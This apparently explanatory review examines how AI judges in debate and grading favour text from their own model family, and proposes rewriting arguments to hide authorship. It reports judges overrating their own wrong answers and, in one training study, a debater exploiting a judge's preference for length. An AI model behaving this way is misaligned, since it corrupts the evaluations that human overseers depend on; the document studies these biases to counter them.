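# Hiding which model wrote an argument to counter judge self-preference

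## What does hiding the author mean, and when does it matter in a debate?

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, now often grade text written by other language models. A model that scores a text or chooses the better of two is called a judge. Some judges choose text from their own model or its close relatives more often than the quality of that text warrants. Hiding the author is one proposed remedy. A separate model rewrites both texts in the same style before the judge reads them, so that the wording no longer shows who wrote which.

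Hiding which model wrote an argument is relevant to AI debate, a method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot easily check for themselves. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two debaters each answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a judge then decides who wins. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice proposes Alaska while Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge, who knew nothing about passports at the start, learns what matters from debaters who each gain by exposing the other's mistakes. The method relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues had human judges in mind, with trained models standing in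 for them in most debates because human time is limited. Many later experiments used a language model as the judge from the outset.

The judge's verdict can serve as the answer to the question being debated. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), debaters read a short story that the judge could not see. Model judges that read the debate picked the right answer to a question about the story 76% of the time, compared with 48% for judges that saw only the question and the two answers. The verdict can also be used to train the debaters, which then learn to write whatever wins.

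### Pairs, orders and definitions

In a pairwise comparison, a judge reads two sides and names a winner. Such judges are known to be influenced by the order in which the sides appear. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave judges two very similar answers from one model and then swapped their order. OpenAI's GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, the older GPT-3.5 in 46%, and Claude-v1, an early model from Anthropic, in 24%. A judge that favors whichever side comes first will appear to favor its own text if that text tends to come first, so careful experiments show every pair in both orders. They differ in how they use the two results. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only when an answer won both times. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, averaged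 the judge's confidence over the two orders, and Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, discarded the pairs on which the judge changed its choice.

An invented debate about which pump a village should buy illustrates the remaining terms. Debater A writes: "It's worth stepping back here. The hand pump wins, not because it is cheap, but because it still works when the power fails." Debater B writes: "Buy the electric one. It lifts four times as much water an hour, and the village lost power on just two days last year." Suppose the arguments are equally strong and the judge is the same model as debater A.

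Over a hundred debates like this one, a neutral judge would choose A about fifty times. If this judge chooses A sixty times, the extra ten are self-preference, the support a judge gives its own text beyond what quality warrants. If A were a smaller model from the same developer and line as the judge, the same excess would be family preference. Some studies, such as *Who Judges Matters* (2026), can measure only family preference because no judge scores its own output. Mahbub and Feng add a stricter notion, harmful self-preference, in which the judge chooses its own answer although the other is objectively better. Counting those cases requires questions with a known right answer.

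Self-recognition, as distinct from preference, means that the judge, when asked which argument it wrote, picks A more often than chance. Panickssery and colleagues use the term without claiming that a model has a sense of self, and they note that a model could prefer its own text without recognising it. An identity cue is anything in a text that helps identify its author. In A's argument, the cues might be the opening phrase, the "not because, but because" construction, or a habit of arguing from what could go wrong.

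### Where the idea came from

Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and some judges also favoured models other than themselves. Because the data were limited and the differences small, the team did not conclude that self-preference existed. They added that a controlled test would be hard because one cannot easily rephrase an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, a problem that still affects attempts to hide which model wrote an argument.

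A year later Panickssery and colleagues presented experiments linking self-preference to self-recognition. They wrote that if further work showed this bias to be as pervasive as position bias, countermeasures such as authorship obfuscation should become part of standard prompting practice. Their concern covered training as well as benchmarks, because a judge that rewards models similar to itself supervises them less well. In October 2026, *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported on Google guidance that lists overrating outputs from the same model family among the known faults of model judges.

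### Three ways for authorship to reach the judge

Labels are the crudest cue to who wrote an argument. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models rate selections of story ingredients on a seven-point scale, with each selection labeled either "your own selection" or "another language model". Selections labeled as the judge's own scored about 0.4 points higher, and it made almost no difference which model had really made them. Brand names also affect verdicts. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), the label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them, regardless of which model wrote the text. The labels shifted the share of preferences by up to 50 percentage points. Labels are also the easiest cue to remove, since deleting a name leaves the argument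 intact.

Style covers word choice, sentence structure, length and formatting. It stays in the text after the names are removed, and a rewriter tries to remove it.

Content is the choice of which facts, objections and examples to use. Chae and colleagues isolated it by having each model pick 20 sentences from a fixed list of 200, so that no model wrote any of the text itself. A simple classifier still identified the right model from its picks 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Judges do not necessarily use the same signal. Without labels, the judges in this experiment showed no overall preference for their own selections, once the analysis allowed for the quality of the selections and left out two judges whose scores barely varied. But the result shows a limit to what rewording can hide, since a reworded argument in the pump debate would still reveal that A chose to argue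 from power cuts.

A text's content includes its conclusion, and a judge may favour a text because it reaches the answer the judge would have reached itself. Mahbub and Feng call this shared belief. Debate differs from ordinary grading when the organisers assign the answers, because shared belief then helps whichever debater is given the answer the judge agrees with, who need not be the same model as the judge. Khan and colleagues had debaters swap answers and averaged the results, so that neither kept the easier side. Swapping makes the comparison between debaters fairer, but the judge's opinion can still make an individual verdict wrong.

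### The proposal, step by step

In a debate the full procedure would run as follows.

1. The debaters complete their exchange as usual.
2. The organisers delete model names and any remarks in which a debater identifies itself, and tag the sides A and B at random.
3. A third-party rewriter recasts both sides under one prompt, with one length limit. This is a model that is neither the judge nor a debater, and ideally comes from neither's family.
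4. The judge reads only the rewritten debate, once in each order, and the organisers combine the two verdicts.

Uniform rewriting applies the same treatment to both texts, but much of the experimental work has used one-sided rewriting, which alters only one. Mahbub and Feng replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms and left the competitor's answer alone. They took the synonyms from a model outside their pool of judges, so as not to favour any of them. One-sided changes are convenient for finding out which cues a judge responds to, but they are awkward as a debate rule because any damage from the rewriting falls on one side. Uniform rewriting avoids this, though a tightly worded argument may still lose more from it than a loose one.

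Prompts from neighbouring fields suggest what the rewriter's instructions could look like. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) uses a few lines to request simple, neutral sentence structure, word choice and tone, without figurative, emotional or persuasive elements. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) goes further, rewriting sentences from peer reviews in two passes. The first removes the first person, abbreviations, hedges and emphatic adjectives and aims for 12 to 25 words. The second reduces each sentence to a bare observation of 12 to 18 words, so advice to add ablations (tests that remove one component of a system at a time) becomes a statement that the paper has none.

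Neither prompt would suit a debate unchanged. Deleting "may" makes a cautious claim stronger, so the judge would read a bolder claim than the one the opponent answered. The second pass for peer reviews also forbids comparisons, which rebuttals have to make. Quotations also need to stay word for word. In the debates of Khan and colleagues, a tool marked quotations that matched the story exactly, and the judge was told to trust only those, so paraphrasing them would remove the best evidence in the transcript. With these exceptions, the rewritten pump debate might have one side argue "The hand pump is the better choice because it works during power cuts" and the other argue "The electric pump is the better choice because it lifts four times as much water an hour, and the village lost power on two days last year."

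An easier option is to leave the text unchanged and tell the judge to disregard style. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) does this for 60 debates between different models and uses a panel of judges to dilute each judge's biases. Only 38.3% of the panel's decisions were unanimous. Every judge also still sees the cues to the author's identity, and the instruction works only as far as the judge can follow it.

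### Which debates are exposed

Favouritism can change a verdict when only one side writes in the style of the judge's own model family. Let *d* be the margin by which A's case is stronger than B's, negative if B's is stronger, and let *b* be the bonus that the judge gives to text in that style. If both sides write in that style, the bonuses cancel and the verdict depends only on *d*. If only A does, the verdict depends on *d* + *b*, and A wins wrongly whenever B's case is stronger by less than *b*.

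Self-preference therefore affects close debates most. Khan and colleagues rated debaters on the Elo scale used in chess, where a debater rated *E*₁ beats one rated *E*₂ with probability 1/(1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)). Suppose, for illustration, that a style familiar to the judge is worth 35 rating points. It would raise a debater's chance of winning from 50% to 55% in an even contest, but only from 90% to about 92% when the debater was already strongly favored.

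In many debate experiments, a model argues against a copy of itself, so any bonus a judge gives to that model's writing goes to both sides and cancels out. Khan and colleagues make this point about their own self-play debates. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters and included a related model, Claude Sonnet 4, among the judges. In one condition, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79% after it read the debate, while that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance. A simple preference for Claude's prose is a poor explanation for it, since Claude wrote both sides.

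The cancellation depends on the two copies writing alike. They may write differently if one has to defend a falsehood, since Khan and colleagues found that debaters with the wrong answer often conceded. There is also no cancellation in consultancy, the usual baseline for debate experiments, because a single model argues for one answer, which is right half the time. A judge from the same family would lean towards the consultant whether the answer was right or wrong, which would push the judge's accuracy towards 50%. Comparing debate with consultancy under such a judge could make debate look better than it is.

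Self-preference can affect debates between models from different families. Cao and Zhao (2025), in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, ran a tournament of eleven models from several developers in which OpenAI's GPT-4o was both the judge and a contestant. It placed itself fifth, although it had come third when the same models answered the questions directly, so any favouritism was not large. In a smaller tournament they tried seven judges, and six of them ranked the four debaters identically. However, a modest bonus might not change the rankings. The only OpenAI debater in that tournament, GPT-4o mini, faced three models from the French company Mistral. It won 191 of its 300 debates when GPT-4o judged and 176 when Mistral Large did. Family preference could explain that gap, but so could ordinary differences between judges. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which had no relative in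 the contest, gave GPT-4o mini only 162 wins. Khan and colleagues also ran debates between different models and saw no clear sign that judges ranked debaters built on their own model more highly. Neither experiment held the quality of the arguments fixed, so neither can rule out a bonus of a few points.

If the judge belongs to neither debater's model family, it can't favor its own family, though it may still prefer one debater's style. Debates between a model and a person seem the most vulnerable to self-preference. Panickssery and colleagues found that all three of their judges preferred their own text most strongly when the alternative was written by a human. However, the judges were comparing news summaries rather than debate arguments, and the human summaries may sometimes have been worse.

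### When the verdict trains the debaters

Judge self-preference can matter during training even when both debaters are copies of one model. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a Llama debater on pairs of speeches for the same side of the same question, using the confidence of a GPT-4-Turbo judge as the reward. The debater therefore learns from comparisons between two drafts. If one draft sounds more like the judge, the self-preference bonus no longer cancels out, and the debater learns to write more drafts like that one. This can happen even if the judge and debater start out as unrelated models.

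*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how quickly a debater can exploit such a preference. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained one Gemini model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Each side's reward was its share of eight judge votes. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's output grew much longer and it soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words restored the balance but made it somewhat harder for the critic to explain itself clearly. This suggests that debaters would also exploit a judge's preference for its own style. Rewriting every draft before the judge reads it would remove most of the reward for sounding like the judge, provided that the rewriter erases the difference in style.

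## Do judges favour their own model family when quality is held fixed?

A judge that usually picks its own answers may simply write good ones. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the eight judges together also put Claude Opus 5 first 69% of the time, so its self-ranking may partly reflect the quality of its answers. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B placed its own answer above only 18.8% of the competing ones, but this was still higher than where the other seven judges ranked it.

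A raw win rate mixes self-preference with quality, so it can overstate or understate the bias. Chae and colleagues' experiment with story ingredients had the same problem. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, showed the largest gap between the scores it gave its own selections and those it gave other models', but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. To separate bias from quality, a study needs a standard of quality that does not depend on the judge under test. Studies take that standard from different sources, which accounts for much of their disagreement.

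### Checking the judge against a panel

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, took their standard from a panel of three models: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They call these the gold judges, and none of them belongs to a family under test. The DBG score is the win rate that a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate that the panel gives the same answers:

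DBG = *W*(judge) − *W*(gold)

A positive DBG score means that the judge overrates itself. As in the earlier debate example, *d* is the quality margin and *b* is the bonus a judge gives its own answer. Chen and colleagues assume that a judge picks its own answer with probability σ(*d* + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) converts any margin into a probability. An unbiased judge picks it with probability σ(*d*). The score estimates the average difference between these two probabilities, which is zero whenever *b* is zero, however good the answers are. The score still depends somewhat on the opponent, because σ is steepest at zero and the same bonus therefore produces a larger score when the two models are evenly matched.

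A contest between Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B, which answered the same everyday requests, shows why the panel is needed. Qwen's answers won 52.3% of the time with Qwen as judge, 50.0% with Llama as judge, and 54.5% with the panel. Compared with the panel, Qwen slightly underrated its own answers and Llama overrated its own. Someone who saw only the two judges' figures might suspect Qwen of favouring itself.

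Chen and colleagues found that self-preference shrinks as models grow, and concluded that larger models make fairer judges. They compared Qwen2.5 models of several sizes with Llama 3.1 70B. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, had a DBG score of 41.7 percentage points, and the 14-billion-parameter model scored 2.1. When they compared two Llama models with each other, the 8B version scored 21.6 and the 70B version 0.4. To check the panel, they asked people to compare 100 pairs of answers, and the panel agreed with the people on 74. The overall win rates were close, at 66% from the panel and 63% from the people.

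A judge that guesses at random can get a high DBG score, a flaw that matters most for small models. Suppose a tiny model's answers deserve to win 8% of the time, and the model cannot tell good answers from bad. If it judges at random, it will give its own answers a win rate of 50% and get a DBG score of 42 points, although it would give any other model's bad answers the same win rate. The smallest Qwen model's score of 41.7 is about what random guessing would produce.

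### Keeping the text fixed and changing the judge

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues used judges from four model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2, and Yi 1.5 from the Chinese company 01.AI. Each family's judge compared every pair of families on 194 prompts in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge scored its own output.

Each comparison hands out one point, which the two sides split if the judge changes its choice when the order changes. Let *P*(*j*, *c*) be the average share that judge family *j* gives to candidate family *c*. The obvious way to look for bias is to ask whether a judge gives its own family *f* more than it gives the other three:

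naive score = *P*(*f*, *f*) − average of *P*(*f*, *c*) over the other three candidates

The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers an average of 0.620. A judge's four averages add up to 2, so the other three families averaged 0.460, and the difference, Qwen's naive score, is 0.160. The Yi judge gave Yi answers an average of 0.497 and the others 0.501, for a naive score of −0.004. On this evidence, the Qwen judge is heavily biased towards its own family and the Yi judge is impartial.

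But the other three judges liked Qwen's answers too. They gave them 0.544 on average, and they gave Yi's only 0.421. The corrected score compares judges on the same candidate, reading down a column of the results instead of along a row:

lift = *P*(*f*, *f*) − average of *P*(*j*, *f*) over the other three judges

The Qwen and Yi judges favour their own families equally, by 0.076 (0.620 − 0.544 for Qwen and 0.497 − 0.421 for Yi).

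| Family | Share from its own family's judge | Average share from the other judges | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 |

(Rounding explains the last digit of Llama's lift.)

Each share can be written as 0.5 + *s* + *g*, where *s* is the candidate family's strength and *g* is whatever a particular judge adds for that candidate. The naive score is then 4/3 × (*s* + *g*) and the lift is 4/3 × *g*, so the correction removes strength. In these data the naive score correlated with strength at 0.95, so it mostly measured which family wrote the better answers.

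Across the four families, the average lift was 0.067, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.053 to 0.084. This lift includes the factor of 4/3, because each of the other judges leans towards its own family, which takes support away from *f* and widens the gap. A neutral judge would give the four families 0.5 on average, while judges from the same family gave 0.551, about 5 percentage points more.

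The lift remained when the team controlled for quality, answer length and the particular families involved. On 248 comparisons where two human annotators agreed on the winner, adding their verdict to the statistical model did not shrink the family effect. The lift was positive in all 72 reasonable ways of running the analysis, but its size is less certain. It ranged from 0.039 to 0.231, and leaving out the Qwen judge cut the main estimate to 0.037.

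Position bias may also hide some of the preference. The judges reversed their choice in 55.4% of pairs when the order changed, and the Gemma judge did so in 78.8%. Every reversal counts as a tie, so any family preference in those pairs is not counted. The lift was 0.211 among pairs with a consistent choice, but this figure cannot replace the main estimate because those pairs are unrepresentative, and Qwen's verdicts count for far more than Gemma's among them.

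Ansari and colleagues applied the same idea to judges ranking their own answers. Their main measure takes the average rank that the other seven judges give an answer and subtracts the rank given by the model that wrote it. All eight judges favoured themselves, by 1.22 places on average in a list of eight. The smallest bias was 0.32 places, for Qwen 3.8 27B, and the largest was 2.94, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The bias hardly changed when the judges ranked without a list of criteria. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced it by 0.09 places, so they favoured their own work even without being told which answer was theirs. The study is weaker evidence about family preference. Judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than outsiders did, but one of those two answers was always the judge's own. The doctors' review of the answers was also unfinished, so the study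 measures quality only by the opinions of other models.

### Allowing for harsh and lenient judges

Ranks can reveal self-preference that scores hide when a judge is harsh overall. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than outside judges did, yet it ranked them 2.22 places higher. It probably marks harshly in general, but marks its own answers a little less harshly than other models' answers.

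Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, dealt with this by regression. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and both trained human raters and the same nine models scored the answers on qualities such as completeness and faithfulness to the source. The regression predicts a judge's score as follows:

score = α + δ + β*S* + γ·*own* + λ·*family* + η + error

Here *S* is the average human score for the same answer, δ is the judge's leniency, β is how closely its scores follow the human ones, and η is any shift that comes with the quality being rated. *Own* equals 1 if the judge wrote the answer, and *family* equals 1 if another model in its family did. γ measures self-preference and λ measures family preference. In the team's example, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If human raters give two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives the other model's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65.

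The GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B underrated itself, mostly on faithfulness. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but about as large as the gap in score between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

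Human scores are an attractive standard because people belong to no model family, but they are noisy, and agreement among the raters was low after correcting for chance. If a judge favours a stylistic feature that it also uses in its own writing but that people are indifferent to, the regression will count the resulting difference in scores as self-preference. This hardly matters for hiding an author, since a rewriter would try to remove such features anyway.

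### Is the judge biased, or just bad at the question?

A popular test for bias counts how often a judge votes for its own answer when that answer is wrong. Some of those votes may come from confusion rather than bias, because the test includes only questions the judge got wrong. A judge that could not solve a problem will probably struggle to assess other solutions to it, just as a student would.

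Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, begin by splitting a judge's overall bias into two parts. Let *A* be the share of comparisons that the judge's own answer deserves to win. Let *U* be the average probability that the judge gives its own answer when that answer deserves to lose, and *M* the same probability when it deserves to win. Then:

bias = (1 − *A*) × *U* − *A* × (1 − *M*)

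The first term is unearned credit and the second is unrecognised merit. A judge can appear fair under this formula without being reliable. If *A* is 0.5, *U* is 0.3 and *M* is 0.7, both terms equal 0.15 and the bias is zero, although the judge picks its own answer 30% of the time when that answer is worse. The formula also reproduces the coin-tossing model. With *A* at 0.08 and both *U* and *M* at 0.5, unearned credit is 0.46, unrecognised merit is 0.04 and the bias is 0.42.

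Harmful self-preference comes from *U*, but confusion raises *U* as well. Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a control. They took each case in which the judge's answer lost to a reference answer, and replaced the judge's answer with a losing answer to the same question from another model. The judge then chose again. Their measure is the average difference:

self-preference = support for its own losing answer − support for another model's losing answer

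If the judge is just confused, it should support both equally. The team reran four earlier experiments this way, with 37,448 comparisons in all, and only about half of the original findings stayed statistically significant. Measured self-preference fell by 68% on questions designed to attract common misconceptions, 79% on everyday requests, 83% on translation and 99% on competition mathematics.

The remaining preference was sometimes large. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers a probability of 62.0%, 19.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers to the same questions. For Llama 3.3 70B, the difference was 23.3 points. Shared belief could explain part of these differences but is unlikely to explain all of them, because the team reported consistent results when they used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as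 the judge.

In other cases the preference vanished or reversed, most strikingly on the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used to link self-preference with self-recognition. There, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave their own losing summaries 18 to 23 points less support than they gave other models' losing summaries.

There are two reasons to treat that reversal with caution. First, Roytburg and colleagues used another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, to decide which summaries had lost. If GPT-5.2 favours OpenAI's style, the GPT-4 summaries that it still marked as losers must have been unusually poor. Second, the summaries that replaced GPT-4's came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3, which may lose more narrowly. Both problems arise because the method matches answers on whether they lost but not on how badly.

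### Comparing texts of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to remove the quality gap before judging began. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the twenty, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Yang and colleagues treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25, the smallest step on the scale. On deliberately difficult cases, this rule agreed with human experts' groupings 79.8% of the time.

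Each model then judged its own answers against equally good ones. A choice counted only if the model picked its own answer in both orders. The share of such firm choices is ρ. The baseline ρ₀ is the same share for comparisons between two other models' answers, with one of the two marked in advance as the target. The bias is the difference:

β = ρ − ρ₀

Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three had a bias near zero. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, firmly chose its own answer in 74.1% of comparisons against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 firmly chose its own in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229.

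Subtracting Yang and colleagues' baseline corrects for a judge's indecision, but it does not quite remove general tastes, such as a preference for long answers, as they intended. Every pair of other models enters the baseline twice, once with each answer as the target, so ρ₀ is half the share of pairs on which the judge sticks to its choice. A judge that prefers long answers and writes them will therefore still score above its baseline.

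A judge can also seem fair only because it is indecisive. Llama 3.2 3B had a bias of −0.001, but it firmly chose its own answer in only 0.7% of comparisons, and its baseline was the same. It almost always changed its choice when the answers were reordered, so there was no preference to measure.

The negative results need similar care because "equal quality" here means that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the answers as equally good. If those two models rate Claude's answers higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 does, Claude will seem biased against itself. Ansari and colleagues used other models' rankings as the standard and found the opposite bias in two newer Claude models.

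### Do objective criteria help?

If favouritism lived only in matters of taste, clear criteria would remove it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that a computer program can check, such as whether an answer contains a comma or whether code passes a given test. They looked only at criteria that an answer fails, and measured how often the judge wrongly passes it. The bias is a ratio:

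ratio = (rate of wrong passes for the judge's own answers) ÷ (average rate for unrelated models' answers)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. For simple instructions, most of the twelve judges were slightly above 1, but the difference was statistically clear for only two. For code, most judges were clearly above 1. GPT-5 passed its own failures twenty times as often as it passed those of unrelated models.

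That figure is less alarming than it sounds. GPT-5 was right about 97% of the code tests overall, so it rarely passed a failure by an unrelated model, which makes the ratio's denominator small and the ratio large. Strong models also tend to fail on hard problems, where any judge makes more mistakes. When Pombal and colleagues compared problems of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. This does not fully answer Roytburg and colleagues' objection, because a problem of average difficulty for the whole panel may still be one that GPT-5 in particular cannot judge correctly.

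Pombal and colleagues also examined HealthBench, a test of medical advice in which many criteria are matters of judgment. They used the majority vote of five large judges as the standard and allowed for each judge's general leniency. GPT-5 gave itself between 4 and 5 extra points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11. The two Llama judges were less likely to pass their own failures than those of unrelated models. On the simple instructions, they found much stronger self-preference when a judge chose between two texts, as a debate judge normally has to, than when it checked a list of criteria or scored one text at a time.

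### Are stronger models fairer judges?

Chen and colleagues found less self-preference in larger models. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that stronger models prefer themselves more, although much of that preference is deserved because their answers are objectively better. Yang and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's quality and its bias.

Much of the conflict arises because the studies counted different things. The total number of self-votes rises with a judge's ability, since strong models win more often on merit. Self-preference measured against a gold panel tends to fall with ability, because weak judges make more random errors and have more bad answers of their own to misjudge. Neither measure shows whether a judge treats its own bad answers differently from anyone else's.

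Roytburg and colleagues reused the answers and preference data that Chen and colleagues released, so the two studies can be compared directly. The table covers Qwen2.5 judges whose answers lost to those of Llama 3.1 70B.

| Qwen2.5 judge | Support for its own losing answers | Excess over other models' losing answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
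| 7B | 35.8% | 3.3 points |
| 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The larger judges look fairer in the middle column but less fair in the last. The smallest model gave every losing answer about half the probability, whoever wrote it, so its large DBG score reflected incompetence rather than favouritism. The 32B model recognised most losing answers, but did so less often when it had written them.

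Part of that rise may reflect real differences in quality. A 32B model that loses to Llama 3.1 70B probably loses by less than a small model does, and a good judge should give it more credit for that. Roytburg and colleagues partly addressed this by limiting the replacements to models of similar overall ability. The results were consistent, though less precise.

Outside the Qwen family, the trend is less consistent. On MMLU, the excess was 0.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 7.3 for the 70B version, but Gemma 2 stayed close to zero even at 27B. Yang and colleagues identified thirteen judges that could reliably spot a clearly better answer. Six favoured themselves, four favoured others and three were roughly neutral. In the medical rankings, the higher-tier model had the larger bias in three of the four families, with Google's Gemini as the exception. Bias differed more between developers than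 between tiers. Both OpenAI judges favoured themselves by more than two places, and no other judge did so by more than 1.24.

In ordinary grading, ability does protect against bias, because a strong model produces fewer inferior answers that it could reward. In the formula for bias, a high *A* shrinks unearned credit even if *U* stays the same. Debate largely removes this protection when the organisers assign the sides, because even the best debater has to defend the wrong answer about half the time. The last column of the table is therefore a better guide to a debate judge's bias than the DBG score.

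### How large is the effect that survives?

No single figure covers every judge. The family lift in *Who Judges Matters* is the easiest to apply to a debate between different models, because it comes from pairwise choices and separates other models in the judge's family from the judge itself. The lift is 5 percentage points over a neutral judge, which matches the 35 rating points assumed in the earlier illustration of an even contest.

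The medical rankings imply a larger effect for a judge's own text. Moving up one place in a list of eight means beating one more of seven competitors, so a gain of 1.22 places is about 17 percentage points in pairwise wins. Part of that gap again comes from the outside judges ranking their own answers higher. If each judge favours only its own answer, the advantage over a neutral judge would be nearer 15 points. Close competition probably magnified the effect. The panel's average ranks for five of the eight models were within 1.3 places of one another, so a modest preference could move an answer past several others ranked about the same.

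Individual judges vary widely around these averages. After the control for confusion, judges' excess support for their own losing answers ranged from below zero to more than 20 points. Llama judges were often at the low end. They had the smallest family lift in *Who Judges Matters*, no measurable family preference in the human-scored data of Spiliopoulou and colleagues, and no positive bias in the equal-quality comparisons. But Llama 3.3 70B also had one of the largest effects that remained after that control, on MMLU, so a lack of bias on one task is weak evidence that a judge will be unbiased on another.

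All of these estimates come from answers, summaries, translations and code, not debates. A debate judge reads two sides that attack each other, and a good rebuttal may expose a weakness that the judge would have missed in its own family's text. Longer exchanges may also increase self-preference by exposing the judge to more text in a familiar style. The medical study provides limited evidence on length because it included simulated consultations as well as single answers. Self-preference was lower in the consultations, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, and did not clearly change as they grew from two turns to eight. But the models in those consultations were talking to a patient and had no opponent. The column-wise comparison could show whether judges favour their own family in debates if judges from several families read the same transcripts and the debaters included models from each of those families.

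## Can judges recognise their own text, and is that why they favour it?

Rewriting both sides of a debate makes a judge fairer only if its favouritism depends on something the rewriter removes. Panickssery and colleagues proposed the simplest explanation in 2024, that a judge prefers its own text because it recognises it. If they are right, a judge that cannot tell which side it wrote should stop favouring that side. Later experiments cast doubt on this explanation. Many models are poor at recognising their own text, and a model may identify a text as its own because it prefers it, rather than the reverse.

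### Two tests of recognition

In the pairwise test, a model reads two texts on the same subject and tries to pick the one it wrote. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the single-text test, the model reads one text and answers yes or no when asked if it wrote it.

The single-text test is harder because the model has nothing to compare the text with. In the pump debate, debater A's opening, "It's worth stepping back here", stands out beside B's clipped sentences, but on its own it could come from any of several models. The model's answer in this test also depends on its general tendency to claim texts as its own. In a pair, that tendency applies equally to both texts, and a model that rarely claims a text must still choose one.

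This willingness varies enormously. When Panickssery and colleagues showed models one news summary at a time, GPT-4's average confidence that it was the author stayed below 20% for every source, including itself. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 claimed nearly everything, with averages above 70% for every source. To compare the models fairly, the team divided a model's confidence about its own summary by the sum of its confidence about both summaries:

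recognition = *c*(own) ÷ (*c*(own) + *c*(other))

If a model puts the probability that it wrote a text at 4% for its own text and 1% for the other, it would answer "no" to both but score 0.8, because its own text gets four-fifths of the total. On one of two sets of news articles, GPT-4 scored 0.71 against human summaries, 0.64 against Llama 2's and 0.53 against GPT-3.5's. Llama 2 scored about 0.5 against every other source.

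A debate judge reads both sides, so it can compare them, which helps it recognise its own text. But nobody asks it who wrote each side, and a model that can identify the author when asked may not consider authorship while judging.

### The experiment behind the hypothesis

Panickssery and colleagues used 2,000 news articles from two datasets. XSUM pairs each article with a one-sentence summary, while CNN/DailyMail uses three or four short lines of highlights. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 wrote summaries in the same formats. Each model then compared its own summaries with those written by the other two models and by people. In separate prompts, the researchers asked it which summary it had written and which it preferred.

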